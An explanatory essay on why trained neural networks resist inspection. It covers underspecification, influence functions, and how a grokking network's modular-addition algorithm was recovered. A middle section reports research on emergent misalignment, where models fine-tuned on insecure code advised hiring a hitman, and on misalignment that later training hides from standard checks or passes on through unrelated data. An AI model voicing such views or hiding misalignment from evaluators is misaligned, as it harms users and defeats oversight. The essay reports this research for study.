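# Why Learned AI Models Resist Inspection

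## What is known about a trained model and what is not

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts them repeatedly until the program does well on examples. Such networks recognise images, steer vehicles and, in the form of large language models, write text and code. Their developers know how the training went and can print out every number it produced, but they usually cannot say by what steps the network gets from a given input to its answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps from the numbers.

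The problem is older than large models. Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, built a neural network that steered a converted Chevy van. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes its design in a few lines. A camera image of 30 by 32 pixels fed 960 input units. Each input unit connected to 5 intermediate units, and each of those connected to 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, for a total of 4,950 connections. To train the network, Pomerleau drove the van for about five minutes at about 4 miles per hour while a program recorded the camera image and his steering and adjusted the connections so that the network imitated him.

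On a run in 1991, the vehicle swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He had written the program and supplied the driving it learned from, but he couldn't tell from either what had gone wrong. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, he found out only by testing the network's responses to many different images. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to steer, and there was none at the bridge.

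Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, traced this type of fault in highway images. Along the stretch of road he had used for training, the left edge of the picture always showed only grass. The size of that dark patch varied with how far the van had drifted, so it predicted his steering well, and training put large weights on the upper corners of the image and largely ignored the middle. On 32 test images with a guardrail on the left, the average steering error more than doubled. He wrote that the network would have driven off the road and crashed if it had been steering alone on that stretch. He first tried adding random speckle to the training images, but this made the problem worse because the speckle hid the thin lane markings and left the large patch of grass visible. Adding false objects like those that come and go at a roadside worked.

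### How a network computes and learns

The units in Pomerleau's network are neurons. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, in his case an S-shaped curve from −1 to +1. Without the non-linear function, any stack of neurons would reduce to one weighted sum. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights, which are the network's parameters, and they stay fixed afterwards. An activation is a number the network computes for one particular input, such as a neuron's output when the camera shows a bend to the left.

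Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list that can contain thousands of numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. Attention layers move information between tokens. For each token, they compute a weight for every earlier token, then use those weights to mix in information from the earlier tokens' vectors. Neuron layers then process each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

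Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. Gradient descent, the standard method, calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. The method then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

A network with a single weight can illustrate one training step. Suppose the network predicts wx, with w = 0.5 and x = 2, and the right answer is 3. The prediction is 1, which is 2 too low, so the squared error is 4. The gradient of (wx − 3)² with respect to w is 2(wx − 3)x = 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. Because the gradient is negative, raising w reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3. The prediction becomes 2.6 and the squared error drops to 0.16.

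Every part of this step is visible. Given enough disk space, one could record the old weight, the gradient, the new weight and both errors for every weight at every step of a real training run. But the only reason for any change in that record would be that it reduced the error on the examples at hand. In Pomerleau's network, the weights from the upper left corner grew because that brought the network's steering closer to his, and the log would have contained no reference to grass.

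*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes training as a search through a family of networks. The architecture (the number and arrangement of the neurons and their non-linear function) defines the family, whose members differ only in their weights and similar constants. The learning algorithm searches for the network whose predictions deviate least from the training labels. Because this criterion concerns only predictions, networks that work differently inside may meet it equally well.

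### Recipe, state and decision logic

People who disagree about whether anyone "understands" a model are often talking about different things. One is the recipe, which is the training code, the data and the loss. Another is the complete state, which is all the parameters and the activations for any given input. The third is the decision logic, which is the procedure the parameters carry out to turn an input into an output.

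Developers have a model's training procedure and can read all of its internal values. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in 2023 that it understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly but not why those operations result in the behaviour. Its researchers could record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them and try any input, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The situation has not changed in principle since. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, says in Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’* that he prefers "glass box" to "black box" because all the numbers are visible and only their meaning is missing.

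Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's parameters to a compiled binary and its architecture to the machine that runs it. A compiler turns a programmer's source code into a binary, which is a long string of machine instructions, and both express the same algorithm, such as a method of sorting a list. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, accordingly defines mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a network's learned weights into algorithms that a human can follow.

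People write the training code, but it contains only a method of searching for weights, whereas the source code of a sorting program contains the sorting method itself. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* explains that software engineers go from goals to source code to binary, while training goes straight from the objective to the parameters, with nothing like source code in between. Someone reverse-engineering a network therefore has no source code to check their interpretation against. No programmer divided the network into functions with one job each, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Gyges notes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that this situation is odd, because people normally reverse-engineer what somebody else made and would not explain, but here the makers are doing it to their own product.

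One way around the missing source code is to build a known algorithm into the network before training it. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning a network whose parameters already implemented an explicit algorithm for analysing textures. This approach requires someone to know a suitable algorithm beforehand, and nobody knows one for writing an essay.

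*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested how well a language model could interpret a network's raw weights. The language model computed local statistics with few errors, and it could even estimate the number of training steps from stored averages close to 0.729, which is 0.9 cubed. When it had to say what the patterns meant, it fell back on models and datasets it already knew. Much of what it got right therefore concerned the training recipe, and the paper warns that even a correct guess at the training dataset is weak evidence that the language model has followed the network's computation.

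### A short recipe and a long result

A trained network's decision logic may be too long to state. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) thought this was likely for hard tasks. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training it consists of millions of weights. They write that although researchers can compute anything they like about the network, nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the elementary operations.

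Lillicrap and Kording hold that understanding, at least so far, requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but three rules, applied in order of importance, make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows such a list for Go. Whatever small set of rules one picks, the remaining ones still carry a lot of information about how to play better, and instructional books have largely failed to capture the game. A network that plays Go well has to contain that information. A network that recognises everyday objects also has to contain a lot of information, because many facts about the world follow from no general rule. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children and clowns. At the time, researchers also could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters,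 and people could not read the shrunken versions either. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, the best way to understand a network is to understand its architecture, loss and learning rule, and they advise neuroscientists to study how brains learn for the same reason.

I would expect most of the disagreement to fall on the premise about compactness, since the rest is hard to dispute.

A network might store many incompressible facts and still use them through a fairly compact procedure. Lillicrap and Kording themselves consider this kind of division between principles and data. And explaining why a network makes a van swerve at bridges does not require a short account of everything the network does.

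Newer measurements also suggest that training makes weights more orderly. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) reports experiments on networks of 0.6 to 13.7 million parameters. The weights start out random, so they have no structure and are hard to compress. Their estimated algorithmic complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that would reproduce them, fell during training and rose when a network began to overfit, or memorise its examples. A person may still be unable to read the order that a compression program can exploit.

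Lillicrap and Kording had in mind networks such as AlexNet and GPT-2, which are now outdated. Researchers have since explained particular behaviours of far larger models, but Gyges estimates that these are still a very small number of the things such models do. Nobody has found the "intermediate language" that Lillicrap and Kording hoped for, in which one could write down a good Go player without training it. They also acknowledged that somebody might one day prove such understanding impossible.

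### Other kinds of opacity

*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (Jenna Burrell, 2016) distinguishes secrecy from two other kinds of opacity, though people tend to treat all three as one. A company may keep its algorithm secret, which disclosure or an outside audit can remedy. A reader may lack the training to follow code, which calls for education. A machine-learning system can also be opaque because optimisation over a great many dimensions produces something that does not match the way humans reason, so that even a specialist with full access cannot understand it.

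A member of the public who uses a commercial chatbot usually faces all of these at once. When a company publishes a model's weights, the model's state is no longer secret, but its decision logic is no clearer than before. Pomerleau wrote the code, collected the data and knew the mathematics, so neither secrecy nor ignorance explains his trouble at the bridge.

### What counts as understanding

*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) observes that a researcher can know every connection in an artificial network, the dynamics of every neuron, the learning rule and the entire training history, and still face the question of what it would mean to understand the network. Researchers have not settled on an answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", with many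 intriguing results but little consensus on a framework. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the most ambitious aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode.

A more modest and more useful definition is that we understand a model when we know enough about its mechanisms to predict what it will do on new inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as repairing a fault. Knowing the mechanisms matters because it allows more predictions. Someone who had only noticed the swerve could have predicted trouble at the next bridge. Pomerleau knew about the grass, so he could also predict trouble with guardrails and passing cars, and could see why the speckle had not helped.

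Researchers who reverse-engineer a network usually decompose it into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions against the network's behaviour. Pomerleau's thesis contains an early example of all three steps. He used the hidden units, the neurons between input and output, as the parts. He described them by drawing their weights as pictures, with light squares for pixels that excite a unit and dark squares for pixels that inhibit it. One unit had a light, road-shaped region on the left and strong positive weights to the sharp-left outputs, so he interpreted it as a detector for a road on the left. This was not quite right, since the unit also responded weakly to a road slightly right of centre.

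For validation, Pomerleau fed in images with the road at systematically varied positions and angles and recorded each hidden unit's activation. He multiplied the activation by the unit's weight to the correct steering output to get the unit's contribution to the right answer. In one network, two of the four hidden units seemed harmful because they pushed against the correct output for almost every road. Pomerleau reasoned that training would have shrunk the weights of units that only did damage, so he checked a wrong output, 15 places along the row. He found that these two units suppressed it, especially on shallow turns, where the other two did not. Another network was trained without any left turns. Its weight pictures gave little hint of a problem, but the test with varied roads clearly showed that it would steer badly on left turns.

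Pomerleau claimed, based on this work, that neural networks "are not just black boxes", and he had a good case for networks of a few thousand weights. But his test depended on knowing beforehand which properties of the input to vary. Road position and angle were obvious choices for driving. He expected useful properties to be harder to find for tasks such as recognising speech or written characters.

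## Why training does not settle how a model decides

The loss scores only outputs, so networks that work differently inside can fit the training data equally well. Some developers also penalise large weights, but this does not specify how the network should get from input to output either.

### Different weights, same function

Consider a hidden layer of 512 neurons. For an input x, the next layer receives the sum

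a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a₅₁₂σ(w₅₁₂·x + b₅₁₂),

where σ is the non-linear function, w and b are a neuron's incoming weights and its constant, and a holds its outgoing weights. Swapping two neurons, along with all their weights, only changes the order of the terms. As *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes, a layer of d neurons has d! such orderings. For 512 neurons this comes to about 10^1166 weight settings, all of which compute the same function.

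Many networks' weights can also be rescaled without changing the network's output. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling its incoming weights and constant doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule, which works for any positive factor. The rule fails for S-shaped functions such as the one in Pomerleau's van.

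These symmetries are mostly harmless to someone trying to understand a network. A reordered network has the same parts doing the same work, so a researcher who understands one ordering understands them all. The main nuisance is that neuron 17 in one training run has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) observes that networks trained from different starting points have very different weights but express similar functions, and that much of the difference in weights may disappear after accounting for reordering.

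Reordering and rescaling preserve a network's output for every input. Training data constrain the output only for the inputs they contain, so networks that fit the same data can still give different outputs for other inputs.

### Same score, different behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured how much training leaves open about how a model decides. They used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which had already learned from a large amount of text. They fine-tuned it 100 times, meaning they trained it further on a smaller dataset for one task. The task, from a collection called MNLI, was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same BERT weights and used the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT varied.

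On new MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples, and there were 526 examples that all 100 got wrong.

The second test, HANS, contains sentence pairs on which shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of its words. This leads a model to conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. On pairs with an added phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", it ranged from 4% to 76%. Guessing would have given 50%, so even the better models handled syntax unreliably. No model scored above 4% on passives.

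Test scores do not show what happens inside a model, but later work found that the difference in scores matched a difference in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes an analysis of the same 100 models. It found that the models that did relatively well on word-overlap pairs lay in a separate basin of the loss from those that failed. A basin is a region of weight settings with low loss, and any path between two basins passes through settings with higher loss. McCoy and colleagues had suspected that the loss had many equally attractive minima, so small accidents of training decided which one a model ended up in.

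Not every difference between runs should be read this way, because some of the variation comes from the limited size of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT on another language task, 1,000 times each. For the smaller size, error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation on unlimited test data was only 0.21. For the larger size, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all of the variation came from real differences between runs. The 66-point range on HANS is too large for a small test set to explain.

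The general problem is usually called underspecification, a name that comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If the pipeline checks only this score, it may return a model that relies on a shortcut even when a better one with the same score exists.

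In one study, researchers trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The researchers also trained ten models to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two of these models were nearly identical in calibration (how well their stated probabilities matched the true rates) on the four camera types in the training data, but differed markedly on a fifth type.

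D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the training data reward a shortcut. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, so a classifier that uses the ink will do better on the training photographs than one that ignores it. That defect should appear in every training run. Underspecification produces different defects in different runs, so a developer who trains only one model cannot tell which of the two problems it has.

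These experiments and the models they used are now old. Nobody is likely to train a frontier model 100 times to see what changes, so recent evidence comes from smaller models or from fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the random seed. It used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, where the usual margin of error is 3.4 points, scores varied between runs by about twice that much. The researchers had been comparing recipes as if there were no variation between runs.

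Training may do more to settle how a model decides when the model is larger. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained from scratch with different seeds. After a period of divergence, larger models came to agree again late in training, but small ones never did. However, this agreement is in outputs, which models can reach by different procedures. For example, researchers have found two algorithms in small networks trained on modular addition.

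### Narrow training with broad effects

A result from February 2025 cast doubt on whether careful inspection of the training data could close the gap. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer was only code, with a security flaw that the answer did not mention. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also advised a user who was fed up with her husband to hire a hitman, and asserted that AI should enslave humans.

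The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the system. They asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o rate the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original 0%. For GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate was about 50%.

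Betley and colleagues used controls to narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce broad misalignment, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. In the most informative control, the insecure code was the same, but the user explicitly asked for it, for example for a security class. This did not produce broad misalignment either, so they infer that the apparent intent behind the code matters, not just the code.

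The 6,000 examples are consistent with either a model that writes bad code but is otherwise harmless or a model that is harmful in general. A person reading them would probably expect the otherwise harmless model.

Replications have been mixed. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models from Alibaba. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, with the largest increase on a test of deception. It also trained open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters with two seeds each, and counted the effect as consistent only if both seeds showed it. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 2 of 12 open models met this standard, and the effect was concentrated in the largest models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026)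 also cites work in which the result shifted substantially when a different judge rated the same answers.

One popular explanation for why fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned is that the model already represents something like a malicious character, which the fine-tuning strengthens. Betley and colleagues cite an OpenAI study that found a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. The explanation does not depend on safety training, because models trained only to predict text also become misaligned after such fine-tuning.

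Another explanation, from research summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), is that general misalignment is a more stable solution than misbehaviour confined to one task and reaches a lower loss. If so, training may be less arbitrary here than it was for the BERT models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for alternative solutions, but found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. They could also predict which answers would later score badly from the model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning, so part of the outcome depends on what the model had learned earlier.

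Both explanations could be right without describing the procedure a model uses to decide. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that different fine-tuned models have similar activation directions associated with misalignment, but that this doesn't show whether the same components produce the behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause as unresolved because researchers have tested each account on a different combination of models, data and training methods.

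Further training can make misalignment harder to detect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took models fine-tuned on insecure code and trained them on examples of good behaviour. The models then gave far fewer misaligned answers to the standard questions, but they still gave some, at a low rate, when the prompt resembled the original coding data. A developer who checked only the standard questions might conclude that the model was fixed.

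### Traits passed on through unrelated data

With insecure code, a reader could see that something was wrong with the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that this is not always possible (*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, 2026, first reported in 2025). They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers made up of numbers and punctuation, and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although it had never seen the instruction.

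The same method transmitted misalignment from a GPT-4.1 teacher fine-tuned on insecure code. The researchers also removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, while students of the control teachers stayed below 1%. Cloud and colleagues call the effect subliminal learning.

Several results count against the possibility that the numbers contain a subtle reference to owls that the filters missed. Putting the numbers into a model's prompt, without training on them, had no effect. A hidden message about owls should also work on any capable model, but transmission generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share the same starting weights.

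Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the effect. For a squared-error loss, the core of the argument is short. Suppose that the teacher and the student start from the same weights and training changes the teacher's weights by a small step Δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight. Now the student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's new outputs. This step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The inner product of the two steps is

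Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, except in the special case where JΔ is zero. Because the teacher's step lowered the teacher's own loss, the student's step lowers that loss too, whatever inputs the student trained on.

The theorem covers one small step from shared weights. It doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps, or whether a particular trait will show up in behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect fragile in open models. It depended on the rank of the LoRA correction, which limits how complex the correction can be. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and the effect vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. At rank 32, a student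 trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the prompt opened with the same standing instruction as in training. Without that instruction, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% before training.

Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to the model's name, "Qwen", in that instruction. Switching on the learned correction only at this word recovered most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere except there produced very little. Researchers can learn considerably more about the mechanism from this experiment than from the numbers in the training data. It is unclear whether the finding also holds for the OpenAI models, since OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

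Other work suggests that the student acquires more than a habit of saying one word. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained students on number sequences and found that their representations of images had shifted towards the teacher's trait by 5.44% on average, compared with −0.08% for students of a neutral teacher. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Adding to the original model the difference between its activations and the tenth generation's produced the preference in about 21% of answers.

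### Explaining a model from its training

Several lines of research nevertheless try to explain a model's behaviour from its training. The most direct approach is to identify the training examples that caused it. Researchers could remove an example, retrain the model and compare the two versions, but this is impractical for a large model because each example would require a full training run. Influence functions estimate how removing an example would change the model, without retraining it.

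Suppose training has reached weights θ that minimise the total loss, and we add one more example z with a small weight ε. To a first approximation, the minimum moves by

−ε H⁻¹ g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on z and H, called the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the total loss. The Hessian measures how strongly the existing data resist a change in each direction. To get the effect on some quantity f, such as the probability of a particular answer, one multiplies by the gradient of f:

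influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ g.

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which is its prediction for every example, and is trained with squared error on the examples 2 and 4. The best w is 3, and H is 4. A new example with the value 6 has the gradient 2(3 − 6) = −6, so the formula gives an increase in w of 1.5ε. With ε = 0.1, that is 0.15, and the true increase is 0.143. With ε = 1, which means adding the example in full, the formula gives 1.5, and the true increase is 1. The approximation is more accurate when each example is a small part of a large dataset.

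Influence is hard to compute because of the Hessian, H. For a model with 52 billion parameters, H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC, which replaces large blocks of H with products of much smaller matrices, and applied it to models up to that size. In larger models, the most influential training texts were related to the prompt more abstractly. A text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the prompt's. This is a clue about the model's procedure, because it suggests that the model does not store the connection between the phrases in a form that works in both directions.

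The estimates themselves may be poor, however. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that they performed badly in most settings. Two of the reasons were errors in approximating H⁻¹ and doubt about whether fine-tuning had reached a minimum. The third, more basic reason is that a change in the weights need not correspond to a change in behaviour. In an extreme case, rescaling a neuron can move the weights a long way without changing behaviour at all.

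Even a perfect estimate of which training examples caused a decision would not show how the network made it. Pomerleau might learn from such an estimate that five seconds of video from a grassy stretch of road made his van swerve, but he would still have to work out that the network was using the grass and not the sky or the kerb.

An approach that needs less computation is to search the training data for a model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens. It uses a sorted index of the text to find the longest passages that match the output word for word, then ranks the documents that contain them (*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, 2026). A match does not show that the document caused the output, because the model might have written the same sentence without it. The search can also miss copied text.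 If the variables in a piece of code are renamed, only short fragments still match, and they match so many documents that the true source no longer ranks first.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied this kind of tracing to a model's moral judgements. Of the words that matched training text, 86% were in the model's written reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. Tracing is therefore weakest for the decision, which is the part we most want explained. It would also miss the source of a preference for owls learned from lists of numbers, because the lists never mention owls.

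Another approach is to watch the structure form by examining checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at many points in training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looked for attention heads, the separate attention computations within a layer, that help with words of more than one meaning. These heads appeared along similar trajectories in models of 14 million and 410 million parameters. In small ReLU networks, *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) predicted how the neurons would divide up the learned function. The prediction errors were 0.04 to 0.07, compared with 0.17 to 0.30 when assuming equal shares, which suggests that the starting weights settle the division early in training. Neither result describes what a large model computes, but researchers can use the timing to decide where to look.

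Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, is an attempt to predict which solutions learning will favour. Its starting point is that neural networks have many weight settings with the same loss. Suppose a model predicts abx, with two weights a and b, and the right answer is always x. Every pair with ab = 1 is perfect, so the minimum is a curve and not a point. For n examples, the theory ranks a region of weights by approximately

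nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest average loss in the region and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the loss rises around it. Lower values are better. An ordinary model with d weights has λ = d/2, which would be 1 here, but along the curve λ is only 1/2 because one direction is flat. With few examples, a region with a small λ can win despite a worse fit. As n grows, the first term dominates and a more complicated solution with a lower loss takes over.

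This could explain why learning sometimes proceeds in sudden stages, and researchers estimate λ at successive checkpoints to detect them. But the ranking applies to Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible settings at once, and it is not clear how closely gradient descent follows it. λ can indicate that a network's solution has become more complicated, but because it is a single number, two quite different algorithms may have the same value.

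## A small network read completely

The neural network that researchers have read most fully only adds two numbers using modular addition, in which the count restarts from zero on reaching a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add with a modulus of 113 and recovered its algorithm from the weights and activations.

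The input consists of two numbers, a and b, and an equals sign. The network turns each number into a vector of 128 entries, its embedding. Four attention heads bring information about both numbers to the equals sign's position, where 512 ReLU neurons process that information. A final set of weights turns the neurons' activations into 113 scores, or logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the number with the highest logit.

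There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs, so it had only memorised the answers. Test accuracy stayed low for thousands of epochs, or passes through the training data, then climbed steeply to nearly 100% after about 10,000. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) had already reported such delayed generalisation in small networks, and researchers now call it grokking.

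### Addition by rotation

The algorithm places the numbers on a circle. With modulus p, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times one goes round the circle while counting from 0 to p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the result wraps around at p because full turns lead back to the start.

The network does not store angles. Its embedding supplies their cosines and sines, and the attention and neuron layers combine these according to two school identities:

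cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A third identity gives the score of each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them in its final weights and compute this step as a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c and a + b differ by a multiple of p. The network computes this score at several frequencies and adds the results.

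With p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the right answer is 1, because 8 − 7 = 1. The scores for this answer and two wrong ones are:

| Frequency | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 1 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The number 2 comes fairly close to the right answer at k = 1 but is far behind at k = 2, where 4 comes close instead. In the sums, the right answer leads both by 3.5.

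With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency is of little use because some wrong answer always scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The trained network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number one above it would score about −2.

### The evidence for this reading

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that everything in the network was periodic. They took the Fourier transform of the embedding to express how its weights vary from number to number as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. The final weights, which turn neurons into logits, consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with under 0.55% of the total by size left over.

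They then checked the neuron activations along the ten directions used by the final weights. Along each direction, the activations matched cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), which explained 93% to 98% of the variance. The sum of the predicted scores over the five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

A good fit could still miss something the network depends on, so they also removed parts. Ablating any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Ablating everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the components the explanation ignored had been making the predictions slightly worse. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss, while removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability.

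Nanda and colleagues did not show how a layer of ReLU neurons produces the sines and cosines that the final weights use. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticises them for leaving this layer a black box. It proposes that the neurons together carry out something like numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up its height at many points.

### What happened during the delay

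Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for its beginnings in earlier checkpoints, and they defined two measures to do so. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its logits, so it falls as the general algorithm takes shape. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the logits. It stays low as long as the network gets these pairs right from memory.

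For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training data. Excluded loss fell along with training loss, and restricted loss stayed high. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss barely changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network built the rotation algorithm. Test loss dropped only afterwards, between epochs 9,400 and about 14,000, as the network removed what it had memorised.

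Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, caused the network to lose its memorised list, because the rotation algorithm solves the task with smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never generalised.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely. It also describes later work that explains grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit. Researchers used this explanation to predict two new effects, which experiments then confirmed. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised stops doing so after further training on too few examples. In semi-grokking, the delayed improvement does not reach full accuracy.

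These measures are seriously limited as a warning system. Researchers can define them only after working out the finished algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when the jump would come.

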